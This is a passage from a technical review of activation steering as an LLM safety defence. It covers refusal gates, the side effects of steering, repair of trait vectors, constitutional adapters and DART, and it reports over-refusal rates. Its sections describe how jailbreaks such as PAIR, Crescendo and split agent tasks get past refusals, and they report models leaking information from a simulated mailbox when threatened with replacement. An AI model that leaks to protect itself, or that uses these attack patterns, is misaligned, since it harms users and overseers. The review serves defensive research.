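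The English axis was still useful in other languages. In nine languages, Yoo and colleagues added a constant multiple of the axis to the activations during a role-play jailbreak. At the highest strength, the rate of clearly harmful answers fell from 51.1% to 22.9%, and strong steering along the English axis worked about as well as steering along each language's own axis. This suggests a developer could reuse the English axis but should set the threshold separately for each language. Yoo and colleagues relied on machine translation without human checks, and they did not measure how the English cap changes the model's answers.

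### Changing the prompt and leaving the answer alone

A steering vector can also do less damage if it acts on fewer tokens. Most steering methods add the vector at every token of the answer, which changes how the model chooses each next word even after a refusal is well under way.

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the vector to only a few tokens of the prompt. The model processes the answer tokens normally, but they still attend to the altered prompt tokens, so the change can influence the whole answer, as a written safety prompt can.

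Bao and colleagues learn the vector and its strength α together, so developers don't have to test many strengths for each new vector. For an activation of n numbers, the entries of the vector start at a size of about 1/√n and α starts at about √n, so the initial change to each number is about the same size in small and large models.

On AxBench, a test of whether a model can work a given concept into its answers, the prompt-only vectors outperformed vectors applied to the whole sequence. They also gave a better trade-off between general ability and resistance to attempts to suppress the concept. In Qwen2.5 32B, the effect could persist in contexts of about 1,000 tokens.

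Prompt-only steering doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but developers can combine it with a gate that does. CAM-Steer does this and steers only the last token of the prompt. MARS also steers the first token of the answer, because an opening such as "I'm sorry" largely determines what follows. However, a gate that acts only on the prompt can't respond if the answer becomes harmful later.

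### Gates on unfamiliar requests

Every gate depends on the examples used to set it. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested two gates, CAST and Latent Guard, on other kinds of requests to Llama 3.1 8B. Latent Guard checks whether an activation is closer to a typical harmful example or a typical harmless one. Its harmful examples came from MaliciousInstruct and its harmless ones from Alpaca. The researchers gave both gates mathematics problems from MATH500 and GSM8K and harmful prompts from AdvBench and JailbreakBench.

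CAST steered the model on many of the mathematics problems, which fits the zero scores that Sheng and colleagues found. Latent Guard instead failed to steer on many of the adversarial harmful prompts.

The mathematics failure is understandable because CAST learned a boundary between harmful prompts and Alpaca instructions, and a problem full of numbers and symbols resembles neither. Its activation could fall on either side of that boundary. If the gate opens when similarity is below a threshold, as in Hermes 2 Pro, unfamiliar requests may be especially likely to trigger it, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine similarity near zero.

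CAST can also fail to steer when it should. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) used CAST to reduce toxic text and found that this happened often, especially in Gemma 2 2B. Raising the steering strength did not help, since the vector was seldom applied.

Kwon and colleagues propose a gate based on whether the model is already inclined to refuse. At each of the L layers, they compute a refusal vector vₗ by subtracting the average activation for harmful prompts that the model answers from the average for harmful prompts that it refuses. Since both groups are harmful, the difference should reflect refusal more than harmful subject matter. For a new request, the score is

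s = (1/L) Σ cos(hₗ, vₗ)

where hₗ is the activation of the final prompt token at layer l. The gate opens if s is above zero. Averaging over all the layers makes the score less sensitive to noise in any one of them, and there is no threshold to tune. In their comparison, this gate separated the mathematics problems from the harmful prompts more consistently than the other two.

Once the gate is open, ALTSTEER tries to produce more than a bare refusal. A second vector represents the difference between refusals that explain themselves and offer a safe alternative, and refusals that do neither. The researchers remove the part of this vector that lies along the refusal direction. At token i of an answer with a maximum length of T, the strengths of the two vectors are

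refusal: λ₁(1 − √(i/T))

alternative: λ₂(1 + √(i/T))

A quarter of the way through the answer, the refusal vector has fallen to half its initial strength and the alternative vector has risen to one and a half times its initial strength. The answer should therefore begin with a refusal and continue with something useful.

Kwon and colleagues report that ALTSTEER gave more constructive safe answers to harmful requests on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B while preserving performance on harmless ones. The improvement was greatest where the model would otherwise give only a short refusal. Results on MaliciousInstruct, one of the four harmful test sets, are weaker evidence because that set had also supplied examples for the gate.

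The gate is seriously limited as a defence because it opens when the model already leans towards refusal, but the requests that most need steering are those the model would answer. By construction, harmful prompts that the model answers tend to score lower than those it refuses. If a jailbreak also weakens the refusal direction, as one string did in Arditi and colleagues' experiment, the gate could stay closed. ALTSTEER may therefore be better at improving refusals than at preventing harmful answers.

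### How much depends on recognising harm

A simple calculation shows how much a gate's mistakes matter. Suppose an on/off gate opens for a share p of harmful requests and a share q of harmless ones. Let A₀ and A₁ be the attack success rates without and with the vector, and O₀ and O₁ the over-refusal rates. If the gate's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, then

attack success = (1 − p)A₀ + pA₁

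over-refusal = (1 − q)O₀ + qO₁

On Llama 3.1 8B, the ungated vector that Sheng and colleagues tested lowered the attack success rate from 52% to 0% but raised the over-refusal rate from 7.6% to 96%. A gate that activated the vector for 90% of jailbreaks and 5% of safe XSTest questions would give an attack success rate of 5.2% and an over-refusal rate of 12.0%. Reducing the attack success rate further would require a gate that catches more jailbreaks, because the vector already stops every attack when it is active.

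The true attack success rate could be higher, because the gate and the model probably tend to fail on the same jailbreaks. Both depend on the same activations, so a jailbreak that makes the model treat a harmful request as harmless may also keep the gate from turning on steering. If the model answered every jailbreak that the gate missed, attack success would be 10%.

Gating therefore makes steering depend largely on recognising harmful requests, which a separate classifier can also do. A gate needs less compute than a classifier because it uses activations the model has already computed, but it is also more likely to miss harm that the model itself fails to recognise. To evaluate a gate, an operator would need to know p and q for requests unlike those used to set it, including mathematics, other languages and new jailbreaks.

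## Side effects of steering on safety and ability

A gate controls which requests a steering vector is added to, but the vector can still have unwanted effects on those requests. The same vector may shift behaviour in the intended direction on one input and in the opposite direction on another. Tan and colleagues (2024) documented this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, which studied contrastive activation addition (CAA), the method that Panickssery and colleagues used on Llama 2. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* that Tan and colleagues found CAA vectors shifted behaviour the wrong way on 30% to 50% of inputs.

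An average increase in refusal can hide harmful requests that the model has become less likely to refuse. If a vector raises the refusal rate by 30 percentage points on 60% of harmful requests and lowers it by 20 points on the rest, the average still rises by 10 points.

### Sharp and flat directions

Azizi and colleagues explain the reversals by the curvature of a loss. They choose a target word y that signals the intended behaviour, such as the "I" of "I can't help with that", and define

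L(v) = −log p(y | x, v)

where x is the input and v the steering vector. The loss is low when the model is likely to begin its answer with y. If v changes by a small amount u, then

L(v + u) ≈ L(v) + g·u + ½ uᵀHu

Here g is the slope of the loss, and H, called the steering Hessian, is its matrix of second derivatives. Suppose H has a curvature of 100 along the first axis, a sharp direction, and 1 along the second, a flat direction. A step of 0.1 along the first axis then adds ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5 to the last term, while the same step along the second adds only 0.005.

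The sharp directions are mostly those that the later layers magnify. How much those layers magnify a change depends on the input, so a small push along a sharp direction can have large and inconsistent effects.

For a model with about 4,000 numbers in each activation, H has about 16 million entries. Azizi and colleagues therefore estimated only its sharpest and flattest directions, using 12 prompts and about 40 seconds of computation per layer. They subtracted the part of v that lay in the 15 sharpest directions. This part made up only 1% to 5% of v's squared length.

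Removing such a small part of a vector can still lower its curvature substantially. The vector (0.2, 0.98) has a length of almost exactly 1, and 4% of its squared length lies along the sharp first axis. Its curvature is 100 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.96 = 4.96. Setting the first number to zero shortens the vector by only 2% but lowers its curvature per unit of squared length from 4.96 to 1.

Azizi and colleagues report that removal reduced curvature by a factor of 1.7 to 12. However, each factor is the curvature of the sharpest direction in the model divided by that of the sharpest direction left after removal. In the example, that ratio would be 100, although the vector's own curvature fell only fivefold. So the reported factors don't show how much the curvature of the real steering vectors changed.

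### Do sharp directions reverse behaviour?

Azizi and colleagues scaled the sharp part up to full length and steered with it alone. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four behaviours at three layers each. In all 36 conditions, the model favoured the wrong opening word on 53% to 100% of the inputs.

This is weaker evidence of reversal than it seems, because steering with random directions gave rates of 60% to 86% in most conditions. The rate also counts every input on which the wrong word is more likely than the right one, even if it was already more likely without steering.

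Curvature alone can't explain a reversal either, since ½ uᵀHu is the same for u and −u, but it can explain why the results are erratic. In another test, the sharp part made Qwen and Llama refuse 95% to 97% of safe XSTest questions, although it had made refusal openings less likely on harmful requests. The sharp part seems to disrupt the models in general more than it pushes them away from refusal.

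With its sharp part removed, the CAA vector produced better whole answers than the original in all 25 comparisons, which covered positive sentiment, honesty and refusal. The table gives the share of harmful requests refused, with ranges across layers.

| | No steering | CAA refusal vector | Sharp part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |

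The CAA vector was supposed to increase refusals but reduced them in both models. At one layer of Qwen, reversing the vector's sign raised refusals from 44% to 68%, still below the rate without steering. Removing the sharp part instead raised them to 98%.

The refusal tests used 50 requests per condition and a high steering strength of 5. The scoring relied mainly on refusal phrases, so some of the apparent loss of refusals could be due to incoherent text. Azizi and colleagues measured over-refusal at lower strengths. Qwen refused 4% of safe XSTest questions without steering. At a strength of 1, it refused 16% with the CAA vector and 11% after removal. The rate at a strength of 5 could be much higher.

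A better starting vector may also make the correction unnecessary. The refusal direction from Arditi and colleagues' method had about half as much of its squared length in the sharp directions, and it produced 100% refusal without the correction. The CAA vectors came from only 20 pairs of examples, so an operator with a poor refusal vector might do better to rebuild it from more or better examples.

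### How a vector for another trait weakens refusal

A vector can also weaken refusal in a more predictable way, by pointing partly away from the refusal direction. Steering with a vector v for some other trait changes the dot product r̂·h, the amount of the refusal direction r̂ in an activation h, to

r̂·(h + αv) = r̂·h + α(r̂·v)

If r̂·v is negative, a positive α reduces that amount, whatever trait the developer had in mind.

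In the earlier two-dimensional example, the harmful mean was (3, 1), r̂ was (1, 0), and the midpoint between harmful and harmless requests was at 2 on the first axis. Suppose a vector for flattery is v = (−1.2, 1.6), so r̂·v = −1.2. Adding it at a strength of 1 moves a typical harmful request to (1.8, 2.6), on the harmless side of the midpoint.

If a jailbreak had already lowered the first number to 2.3, a strength just above 0.25 would be enough to cross the midpoint. So a weak vector could make jailbreaks more successful even while the model still refuses plain requests.

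Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, looked for this effect in six models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They made CAA vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness, self-awareness and opposition to LGBTQ rights, but left out vectors for refusal itself. They sent each model the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, both in plain words and inside two simple, ready-made jailbreaks, and varied the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5.

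On plain requests, the vectors usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With the jailbreaks, some vectors raised it by as much as 57 points and others lowered it by as much as 50. The sycophancy and openness vectors generally raised it, as might be expected, since both traits could make a model more compliant. Other effects were harder to predict from the trait. The vectors for coordinating with other AI systems and for opposing LGBTQ rights both made models more resistant. Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect.

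The overlap with the refusal direction predicted these effects much better than the meaning of the trait did. For each vector, Li and colleagues calculated the average change in attack success per unit of strength,

slope = (ASR at 1.5 − ASR at −1.5) / 3

and compared it with the cosine similarity between the vector and the refusal direction. Under one of the jailbreaks, the similarity explained at least 85% of the variation in five of the six models. In Qwen 7B, a cosine lower by 0.1 went with about 12.5 more points of attack success per unit of strength. The relationship was steeper in larger models. It was absent in the smallest model, Qwen 3B, under this jailbreak, although it appeared there in the other two tests. Each of these fits rests on only nine vectors.

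### How much the overlap explains

If the overlap caused the whole effect, removing it should restore the original attack success rate. In the example, subtracting the part of (−1.2, 1.6) that lies along r̂ leaves (0, 1.6), which doesn't change r̂·h.

When Li and colleagues removed the overlap from the real vectors, the average change in attack success shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. In Qwen 14B under one jailbreak, it fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. So although the overlap is a good warning sign, one refusal direction accounts for a fairly small part of the damage. Li and colleagues suggest that the vectors also overlap with other directions involved in refusal, or that later layers restore the removed part.

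*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) also points to causes other than this overlap. Steering in random directions raised compliance with harmful requests to between 1% and 13%, and apparently harmless directions raised it too. A random direction is almost at right angles to the refusal direction, so the dot product would predict hardly any effect. The model's trained refusals may depend on activations staying within a familiar range, and steering in almost any direction could move them outside it.

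The vectors also changed how often Qwen models refused harmless requests. The self-awareness vector, which pointed away from refusal, reduced these refusals, while the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights increased them sharply.

Steering mostly preserved general ability, but the evidence is patchy. Li and colleagues tested three of the nine vectors on MMLU. Scores stayed within 4 points of the original in four models, but fell by up to 8.5 points in Llama 2 7B and rose by up to 12.3 in Qwen 7B. A vector is unlikely to add that much knowledge, so the rise may come from a change in how the model formatted its answers. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, each of the four Qwen models scored exactly the same with and without steering, so the vector may not have been active during that test.

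### Fewer refusals, weaker resistance to jailbreaks

Some operators may steer away from refusal on purpose, because their model rejects too many harmless questions. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five ways to do this on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters:

- Difference of means contrasts the desired answers with refusals of alarming but harmless questions.
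- A linear probe trains a simple classifier to separate the same two groups and uses its weights as the vector.
- A supervised steering vector (SSV) is trained directly to make the desired answers more likely.
- ReFT-r1 combines the training goals of the probe and the SSV.
- Partial orthogonalisation finds one direction for mistaken refusals and another for proper ones. It subtracts some of their overlap from the first direction, then removes what is left of that direction from the model's activations.

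Goyal and Daumé included harmful requests paired with refusals among the desired examples for the first four methods, to preserve refusals of such requests. The last method protects these refusals by design.

The table shows results for two of the models. The "no steering" rows give percentages, and the other rows give changes in percentage points. The last two columns show the share of harmful requests that received a safe answer.

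| | Safe OR-Bench questions answered | MMLU | Safe answers, plain requests | Safe answers, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B, no steering** | 43% | 55% | 97% | 55% |
| Difference of means | +15 | −7 | −4 | −28 |
| Linear probe | +32 | 0 | −10 | −30 |
| SSV | −21 | −8 | +1 | −19 |
| ReFT-r1 | +5 | +3 | −3 | −23 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | +57 | −1 | −3 | −25 |
| **Qwen2.5 7B, no steering** | 52% | 62% | 88% | 60% |
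| Difference of means | +34 | −3 | −2 | −16 |
| Linear probe | +38 | −2 | −3 | −14 |
| SSV | −2 | −29 | +5 | −5 |
| ReFT-r1 | +38 | −1 | −3 | −18 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | +35 | −2 | +5 | −12 |

Testing only plain harmful requests would have missed most of the loss in safety. Steering with difference of means made Llama only 4 points less safe on those requests, but with jailbreaks it raised the share of harmful answers from 45% to 73%. Every method also lowered the other two models' resistance to jailbreaks, by 8 to 16 points.

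Partial orthogonalisation gave the best balance on these two models. On Llama, it raised the share of safe OR-Bench questions answered to 100% and barely changed responses to plain harmful requests, but it lowered resistance to jailbreaks by 25 points.

SSV did the most damage to general ability. Qwen's MMLU score fell from 62% to 33%, and its score on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 19% to 2%. The model also answered slightly fewer of the safe OR-Bench questions. Without the extra examples of proper refusals, SSV lowered the MMLU score by only 3 points, so the method doesn't inherently cause such a large drop. The reported steering strength for SSV on Qwen was three times the strength used in training, which may have contributed to the damage.

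### Why ordinary refusals survive

Goyal and Daumé plotted the activations in two dimensions and found that harmful requests with jailbreak text were much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones were. They argue that steering towards compliance therefore affects these disguised requests as well as the harmless ones it is meant to help.

Steering a model to refuse fewer harmless questions could also make it answer jailbreaks. Suppose a model refuses when the first number in its activation is above 2. This number is 3 for a plain harmful request, 2.3 for a jailbroken one, and 2.2 for a harmless question that sounds dangerous. A steering vector that subtracts 0.5 lowers these values to 2.5, 1.8 and 1.7. The model now answers the harmless question and still refuses the plain harmful request, but it also answers the jailbroken one.

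Examples of plain harmful requests do little to prevent this, because their activations are far from the boundary. On Llama 3.1 8B, the first four methods reduced safe answers to jailbreaks by 27 to 32 points without these examples and by 19 to 30 points with them. The researchers also used plain requests to choose the steering strength. Including jailbreaks in that choice might help, but they warn that the improvement may not carry over to new attacks.

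Steering models to rely more on text supplied with a question led to a similar problem. Five methods made Llama 3.1 8B give the text's answer 17 to 22 percentage points more often when that answer contradicted the model's own knowledge. Accuracy hardly changed when no text was supplied, but it fell from 46% to between 21% and 25% when the text was irrelevant. The vectors seem to have made the model rely more on the text whether or not it answered the question.

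### Learning which part of a vector to remove

Removing the known refusal direction repaired only some of the damage in Li and colleagues' experiments. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (August 2026), Li and Kasneci, two members of that team, instead used an optimiser to find the direction to remove. Their method, Constrained Ablation for Safe Steering (CAST), is unrelated to the gate of the same name.

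Given a steering vector v, the method learns a direction b̂ of length 1 and computes

ṽ = v − (b̂·v)b̂

It then scales ṽ back to the original length of v. The optimiser has to balance three quantities:

- S measures how much refusal the model loses on harmful requests.
- E measures how far its answers move away from those that the original vector produced for the intended trait.
- F measures how much refusal it gains on harmless requests.

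Judging whole answers would give the optimiser no slope to follow, so S and F use the probabilities of refusal tokens such as "cannot". If p(s) is the probability of token s without steering and q(s) its probability with steering, then for harmful requests

S = average of Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s))

where the sum covers only refusal tokens. If steering halves the probability of one such token from 0.8 to 0.4, the term is 0.8 × log 2, or about 0.55. If it raises the probability to 0.9, the term is about −0.09, so the optimiser gets a small reward for making refusals stronger than they were before steering. F swaps p and q and uses harmless requests. E compares the probabilities of all tokens.

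The aim is to minimise S while keeping E below a small tolerance ε and F at or below zero. The optimiser therefore minimises

S + λ₁(E − ε) + λ₂F

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ adjust themselves during training. For example, after each step

λ₁ ← max(0, λ₁ + η(E − ε))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. While the new vector changes the trait too much, λ₁ grows and the optimiser pays more attention to E. Once E is within the tolerance, λ₁ shrinks and S matters more. A developer only has to choose the tolerances, not a fixed weight for each goal, although Li and Kasneci still tuned the starting weights and adjustment rates for each model.

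The training data contained 1,844 harmful requests (some wrapped in jailbreaks), 1,000 harmless questions from OR-Bench's hard subset, and 800 to 900 prompts for each trait. The researchers repaired vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows attack success rates for plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak, three of which were not in the training data. Each cell gives the mean over traits and attacks, followed by the worst case.

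| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% / 43.5% | 9.0% / 20.6% | 1.5% / 4.7% |
| Original vector | 35.0% / 63.5% | 26.8% / 59.5% | 12.5% / 51.2% |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% / 61.4% | 18.8% / 35.9% | 10.8% / 51.4% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% / 29.5% | 7.5% / 20.3% | 2.3% / 8.3% |

The learned direction removed nearly all of the added risk, and the repair also worked on the jailbreaks not used in training. The repaired vectors still changed the intended trait, on average by 105% of the original amount in Qwen 7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen 14B. Refusals of safe XSTest questions rose by at most 3.2 points compared with no steering.

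### How separable the damage is

Li and Kasneci conclude that the part of a vector that harms safety is largely separate from the part that produces the trait. Their results support this only when the optimiser's constraints are in place. In a test on Llama with the corrigibility vector, removing both constraints lowered attack success by another 2.3 points, but the model's refusal rate on harmless requests rose by 50 points and it mostly lost the intended trait.

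Besides removing a harmful component, the method may add a refusal component to a steering vector that had none. Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0) and the steering vector is (0, 1). If the optimiser returns b̂ = (−0.6, 0.8), subtracting the steering vector's component along b̂ gives (0.48, 0.36), and rescaling gives (0.8, 0.6), which points strongly towards refusal. The limits on E and F restrict changes like this, but the formula allows them.

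Added refusal might explain part, but not all, of why attack success in Qwen 7B fell well below the rate without steering. Attack success was also lower when the researchers applied the repaired vector in reverse, which should have made the model less likely to refuse. Perhaps the vector interferes with the jailbreaks themselves when applied in either direction.

The repair is also specific to each vector. The learned directions for the three traits had cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.84, so they overlapped but were not interchangeable. When Li and Kasneci averaged the three directions for Qwen 7B and removed that average from a sycophancy vector, the vector's increase in attack success fell from 10.6 points to 4.7. A full repair would require rerunning the optimisation for each new vector, which took about 90 minutes on an A100 processor for the two smaller models.

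## Long texts, long conversations and agents

A system prompt stays at the top of a conversation, so once an agent has read a dozen web pages, tens of thousands of tokens can separate a safety prompt there from the request it is meant to stop. A steering vector doesn't have this problem, because the operator can add it at every token, with the same strength at the last token as at the first.

### How attention to a prompt fades

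When a token attends to earlier text, the model gives each earlier token j a score sⱼ and turns the scores into weights:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ)

Attention weights add up to 1 across all tokens so far, so new tokens can only gain weight at the expense of others. Suppose a safety prompt has 100 tokens and each gets 50 times the weight of an ordinary token. With 900 other tokens in the conversation, the prompt receives 5,000/5,900 of the attention, or about 85%. With 65,536 others, it receives 5,000/70,536, or about 7%.

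Real models are more complicated, because they calculate attention many times in each layer and the prompt can also influence the answer through the tokens in between. But the fading does seem to happen. Lowet and Kurzeja cite a 2024 study by Kenneth Li and colleagues, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, for the finding that attention to the system prompt decays over long dialogues.

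### Two corpora and a subtraction

The constitutional adapters that Lowet and Kurzeja presented in September 2026 are meant to keep working throughout long conversations. The researchers first trained adapters and vectors on refused harmful requests and successful jailbreaks, but these did poorly against jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They then switched to examples of good conduct that included no harmful requests or jailbreaks.

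The researchers started from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, which is about 34,000 tokens on honesty, helpfulness, avoiding harm and accepting human oversight. Claude Opus 5 extracted 40 principles from it, invented situations that test each one, and wrote documents about them. About 2,000 documents are conversations in which a user asks an assistant for advice about a dilemma, such as whether to get round an oversight rule to reach a reasonable goal. Another 16,000 are stories about an AI character who behaves as the constitution describes. After filtering out weak documents and any that named Claude or Anthropic, they had about 45 million tokens.

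A model trained on this text would pick up its format and Claude's habits of phrasing as well as its values. To separate these effects, Lowet and Kurzeja used almost the same process to build a control corpus of the same size. It started from an invented handbook on careful work, with sections such as "Mistakes and spoiled work" and nothing about ethics or AI. Its conversations are about topics like gardening and planning a trip. The researchers also evened out verbal tics, cutting stock phrases to under 1%. For example, a third of the system prompts in the constitutional corpus had opened with "Deployment context:".

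On each corpus they trained a rank-4 weight adapter and a set of ReLU-gated steering vectors, one for each layer. The training only made the next token of each document more likely. They then subtracted the control version from the constitutional one. For the adapters, with C for constitution and K for control, this gives

W + α(ΔW_C − ΔW_K)

Suppose at some token the constitutional adapter shifts an activation by (0.6, 0.5) and the control adapter shifts it by (0.6, −0.1). Subtracting the control shift from the constitutional shift gives (0, 0.6). The first component, which might represent style, cancels out because both adapters shift it by the same amount.

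Gated vectors can't be subtracted number by number. If both gates were max(0, h₁), where h₁ is the first number in the activation, subtracting one gate's parameters from the other's would leave a gate that never opens, even if the two vectors were very different. Lowet and Kurzeja therefore calculate both outputs from the same activation and subtract those:

h ← h + α[f_C(h) − f_K(h)]

They call both results constitutional adapters, although the second is a set of vectors.

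Training on the control corpus alone made the model less safe. Averaged over four ready-made jailbreaks, the attack success rate rose from 35% to 48% with the control adapter and to 57% with the control vectors. Even so, two checks count against the idea that the subtraction works simply by removing something that discourages refusal, which would make it a form of refusal steering. The control vectors were almost at right angles to the refusal direction, and applying the control versions in reverse also weakened the model's defences.

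### Padding between the prompt and the attack

Lowet and Kurzeja compared these methods with a refusal vector and two system prompts on Qwen3.5-4B. One prompt was a short instruction to refuse harmful requests, and the other was a 7,700-token abridgement of the constitution. To test whether their effects faded, they inserted up to 65,536 tokens of *The Horse in History*, a 1908 book, between the system prompt and a jailbreak.

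Without the book, the safety prompts protected the model about as well as the other methods did. As the padding grew, the prompts lost their effect, and eventually the model did worse with a safety prompt than with the padding alone. The refusal vector and the constitution-trained objects stayed effective at every length. The jailbreak succeeded against the undefended model 55.2% of the time with no padding, 47.5% with 8,192 tokens of padding and 64.1% with 65,536.

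Fading attention can explain why a prompt stops helping, but not why it starts to do harm. The prompts' wording may be partly responsible for the harm. The short prompt ends with an instruction to help with legitimate requests "fully, directly, and without hedging", and the constitution lists many kinds of needless refusal to avoid. If the rule about harmful requests loses its influence first, the remaining text could push the model towards compliance. This is a guess that the experiment doesn't test.

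The result also covers only one type of jailbreak, because padding alone had large effects on the others. It comes from a model in which 24 of the 32 layers use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of earlier text instead of looking back at each token. A safety prompt might last longer in a model with ordinary attention in every layer.

### Attackers who keep trying

The table gives attack success rates on the same model without padding. The rates are calculated from the baseline and changes that Lowet and Kurzeja report, and the last two rows average three training runs. In "best of 75", the attacker sends up to 75 randomly altered versions of a request. In PAIR, another model rewrites the request after reading the answers. Crescendo and ActorAttack are multi-turn attacks.

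| | Ready-made jailbreaks | Best of 75 | PAIR | Crescendo | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.9% | 76.1% | 44.3% | 99.2% | 95.0% |
| Safety prompt | 13.0% | 15.6% | 26.2% | 96.0% | 90.1% |
| Constitution prompt | 11.5% | 31.6% | 18.9% | 98.6% | 91.7% |
| Refusal vector | 10.9% | 24.3% | 3.7% | 90.9% | 88.1% |
| Constitutional adapter, vectors | 11.5% | 28.7% | 13.8% | 83.9% | 51.0% |
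| Constitutional adapter, weights | 3.9% | 13.0% | 3.1% | 75.3% | 58.8% |

The prompts worked well against fixed and random attacks, less well against PAIR, and hardly at all against the multi-turn attacks. The constitutional adapters did much better against the multi-turn attacks, but three in four Crescendo attacks still succeeded against the better adapter.

Position can't be the whole explanation, since the refusal vector also acts at every token and did only slightly better than the prompts in the last two columns. Its direction comes from comparing openly harmful requests with harmless ones, and a message halfway through a gradual attack may resemble neither. The constitutional corpus was written around situations that put pressure on a principle. Those situations may be closer to these attacks, although the corpus's sample conversations are only one exchange long.

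An operator could also end up with weak vectors by chance. The vectors reduced Crescendo's success rate by 3.5, 14.3 and 28.2 percentage points in three training runs that differed mainly in the order of the documents. The vectors from the weakest run did about as well as the short safety prompt.

### Misbehaviour that nobody asked for

A model can also cause harm when nobody has made a harmful request. Lowet and Kurzeja tested this in two ways. One was an automated audit, in which a Claude model simulated users and tools for up to 15 turns. Another Claude model scored the tested model from 1 to 10 on six kinds of bad behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions or evading instructions.

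The other test is the simulated mailbox from which a model can leak embarrassing information. It comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a suite by Lynch and colleagues. Some versions give the model an explicit goal, and some threaten it with replacement or restrictions. A leak counts only if the model sends the email.

The table shows both tests, together with the costs of each method. A lower audit score is better.

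| | Audit score | Leaked information | Safe XSTest questions refused | Coding tasks solved | Correct tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6.3 | 39% | 5% | 46% | 78% |
| Safety prompt | 5.6 | 41% | 10% | 44% | 77% |
| Constitution prompt | 6.0 | 21% | 13% | 45% | 72% |
| Refusal vector | 3.9 | 8% | 15% | 44% | 77% |
| Constitutional adapter, vectors | 2.8 | 3% | 26% | 38% | 65% |
| Constitutional adapter, weights | 3.9 | 3% | 24% | 25% | 64% |

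The short safety prompt made no difference to leaking. It instructs the model to refuse harmful requests, but in this scenario the model leaks without being asked. The constitution prompt, which also covers the model's own conduct, nearly halved the rate. The difference must come from the prompts' content, because both had the same position. It can't be explained by Lowet and Kurzeja's suggestion that such a prompt can help when it is close to the relevant text.

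Some of the improvement in leaking may come from damage to the model. The control vectors, trained on advice about careful work and not on ethics, still cut leaking to 15%. But they also reduced correct tool calls from 78% to 45%, and a model has to use its mailbox properly to leak through it. With the control adapter, the model lost about 10 points of tool accuracy but leaked as often as before, so the drop to 3% with the constitutional weight adapter is probably a real change in behaviour.

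The audit results may also be biased, because Claude Opus 5 both wrote the training documents and scored the audit. It might give higher scores to answers that resemble its own writing.

### What the constitutional adapters cost

Lowet and Kurzeja report that over-refusal rose by 10 to 18 points, averaged over XSTest and the hard part of OR-Bench. The model already refused 76% of the OR-Bench questions, so there was less room for an increase on that benchmark. On XSTest alone, refusals rose about fivefold.

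The runs that resisted attacks best also tended to refuse most. The strongest weight adapter cut Crescendo's success rate to 65% but refused 40% of the safe XSTest questions. But the method does more than raise refusals. Another run refused only 12% of those questions, fewer than the refusal vector did, and ActorAttack succeeded against it 67% of the time, compared with 88% for the refusal vector.

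The weight adapter's more serious drawback is the loss of coding ability. With it, the model solved 25% of the coding tasks instead of 46%, though general knowledge and mathematics scores fell by only a few points. On this evidence, the plain refusal vector looks like the better choice for an agent that mainly writes code or calls tools, because it cut leaking to 8% with hardly any loss of coding or tool accuracy. The adapter is more useful for a chat service concerned about long, manipulative conversations, because it gave a better trade-off against multi-turn attacks than refusal steering at every strength tested. The gated vectors did so only at a strength of 1 or more.

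These figures come from a model with 4 billion parameters. Lowet and Kurzeja tried three others, none larger than 8 billion, and found smaller and more variable effects. They did not test attacks optimised against the adapter because, they say, it is meant for models whose users cannot access the internals. DefensiveTokens looked nearly perfect on some tests until an attacker could optimise against them, so the missing test matters if an adapter might leak.

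### A reminder close to the action

*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) presents DART, a method that uses a vector to detect trouble and a short written reminder, rather than steering, to stop it.

The vector u separates changes in activation during attacks from changes during normal work. If hᵢ is the activation before a new message or tool result and hᵢ₊₁ the activation after it, that step scores (hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ)·u. Adding up the scores cancels everything in between and leaves

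A = (h_latest − h_start)·u

DART intervenes when A passes a threshold, but over a long task, small errors in the scores also add up. In one check on Qwen3 8B, harmless steps scored about −6 on average, so the total drifted downwards. In all 40 attacked runs, it was highest at the first step, before the attack arrived. Wang and colleagues fixed this by removing from u the directions in which harmless steps usually move. On ASEval, a test with malicious instructions hidden among ordinary steps, this raised the share of attacks detected from 7–40% to 60–85%, depending on the model.

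When DART intervenes, it adds a reminder just before the agent's next action. The reminder contains the step that contributed most to the total and an instruction not to carry it out. On MT-AgentRisk, where the attacker splits a harmful task into harmless-looking steps, DART cut average attack success over six models from 84% to 25%. ToolShield, which gives the agent fixed safety guidance throughout the task, reduced it only to 55%. On ASEval, DART lowered attack success from 97% to 52%. DART also reduced the share of harmless MT-AgentRisk tasks that the agents accepted, from 93% to 85%.

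The scoring favours DART because an attack counts as stopped if the agent's final response is a refusal, and the reminder tells the agent to say it can't help. An agent that had done something harmful in an earlier step could still pass by refusing at the end.

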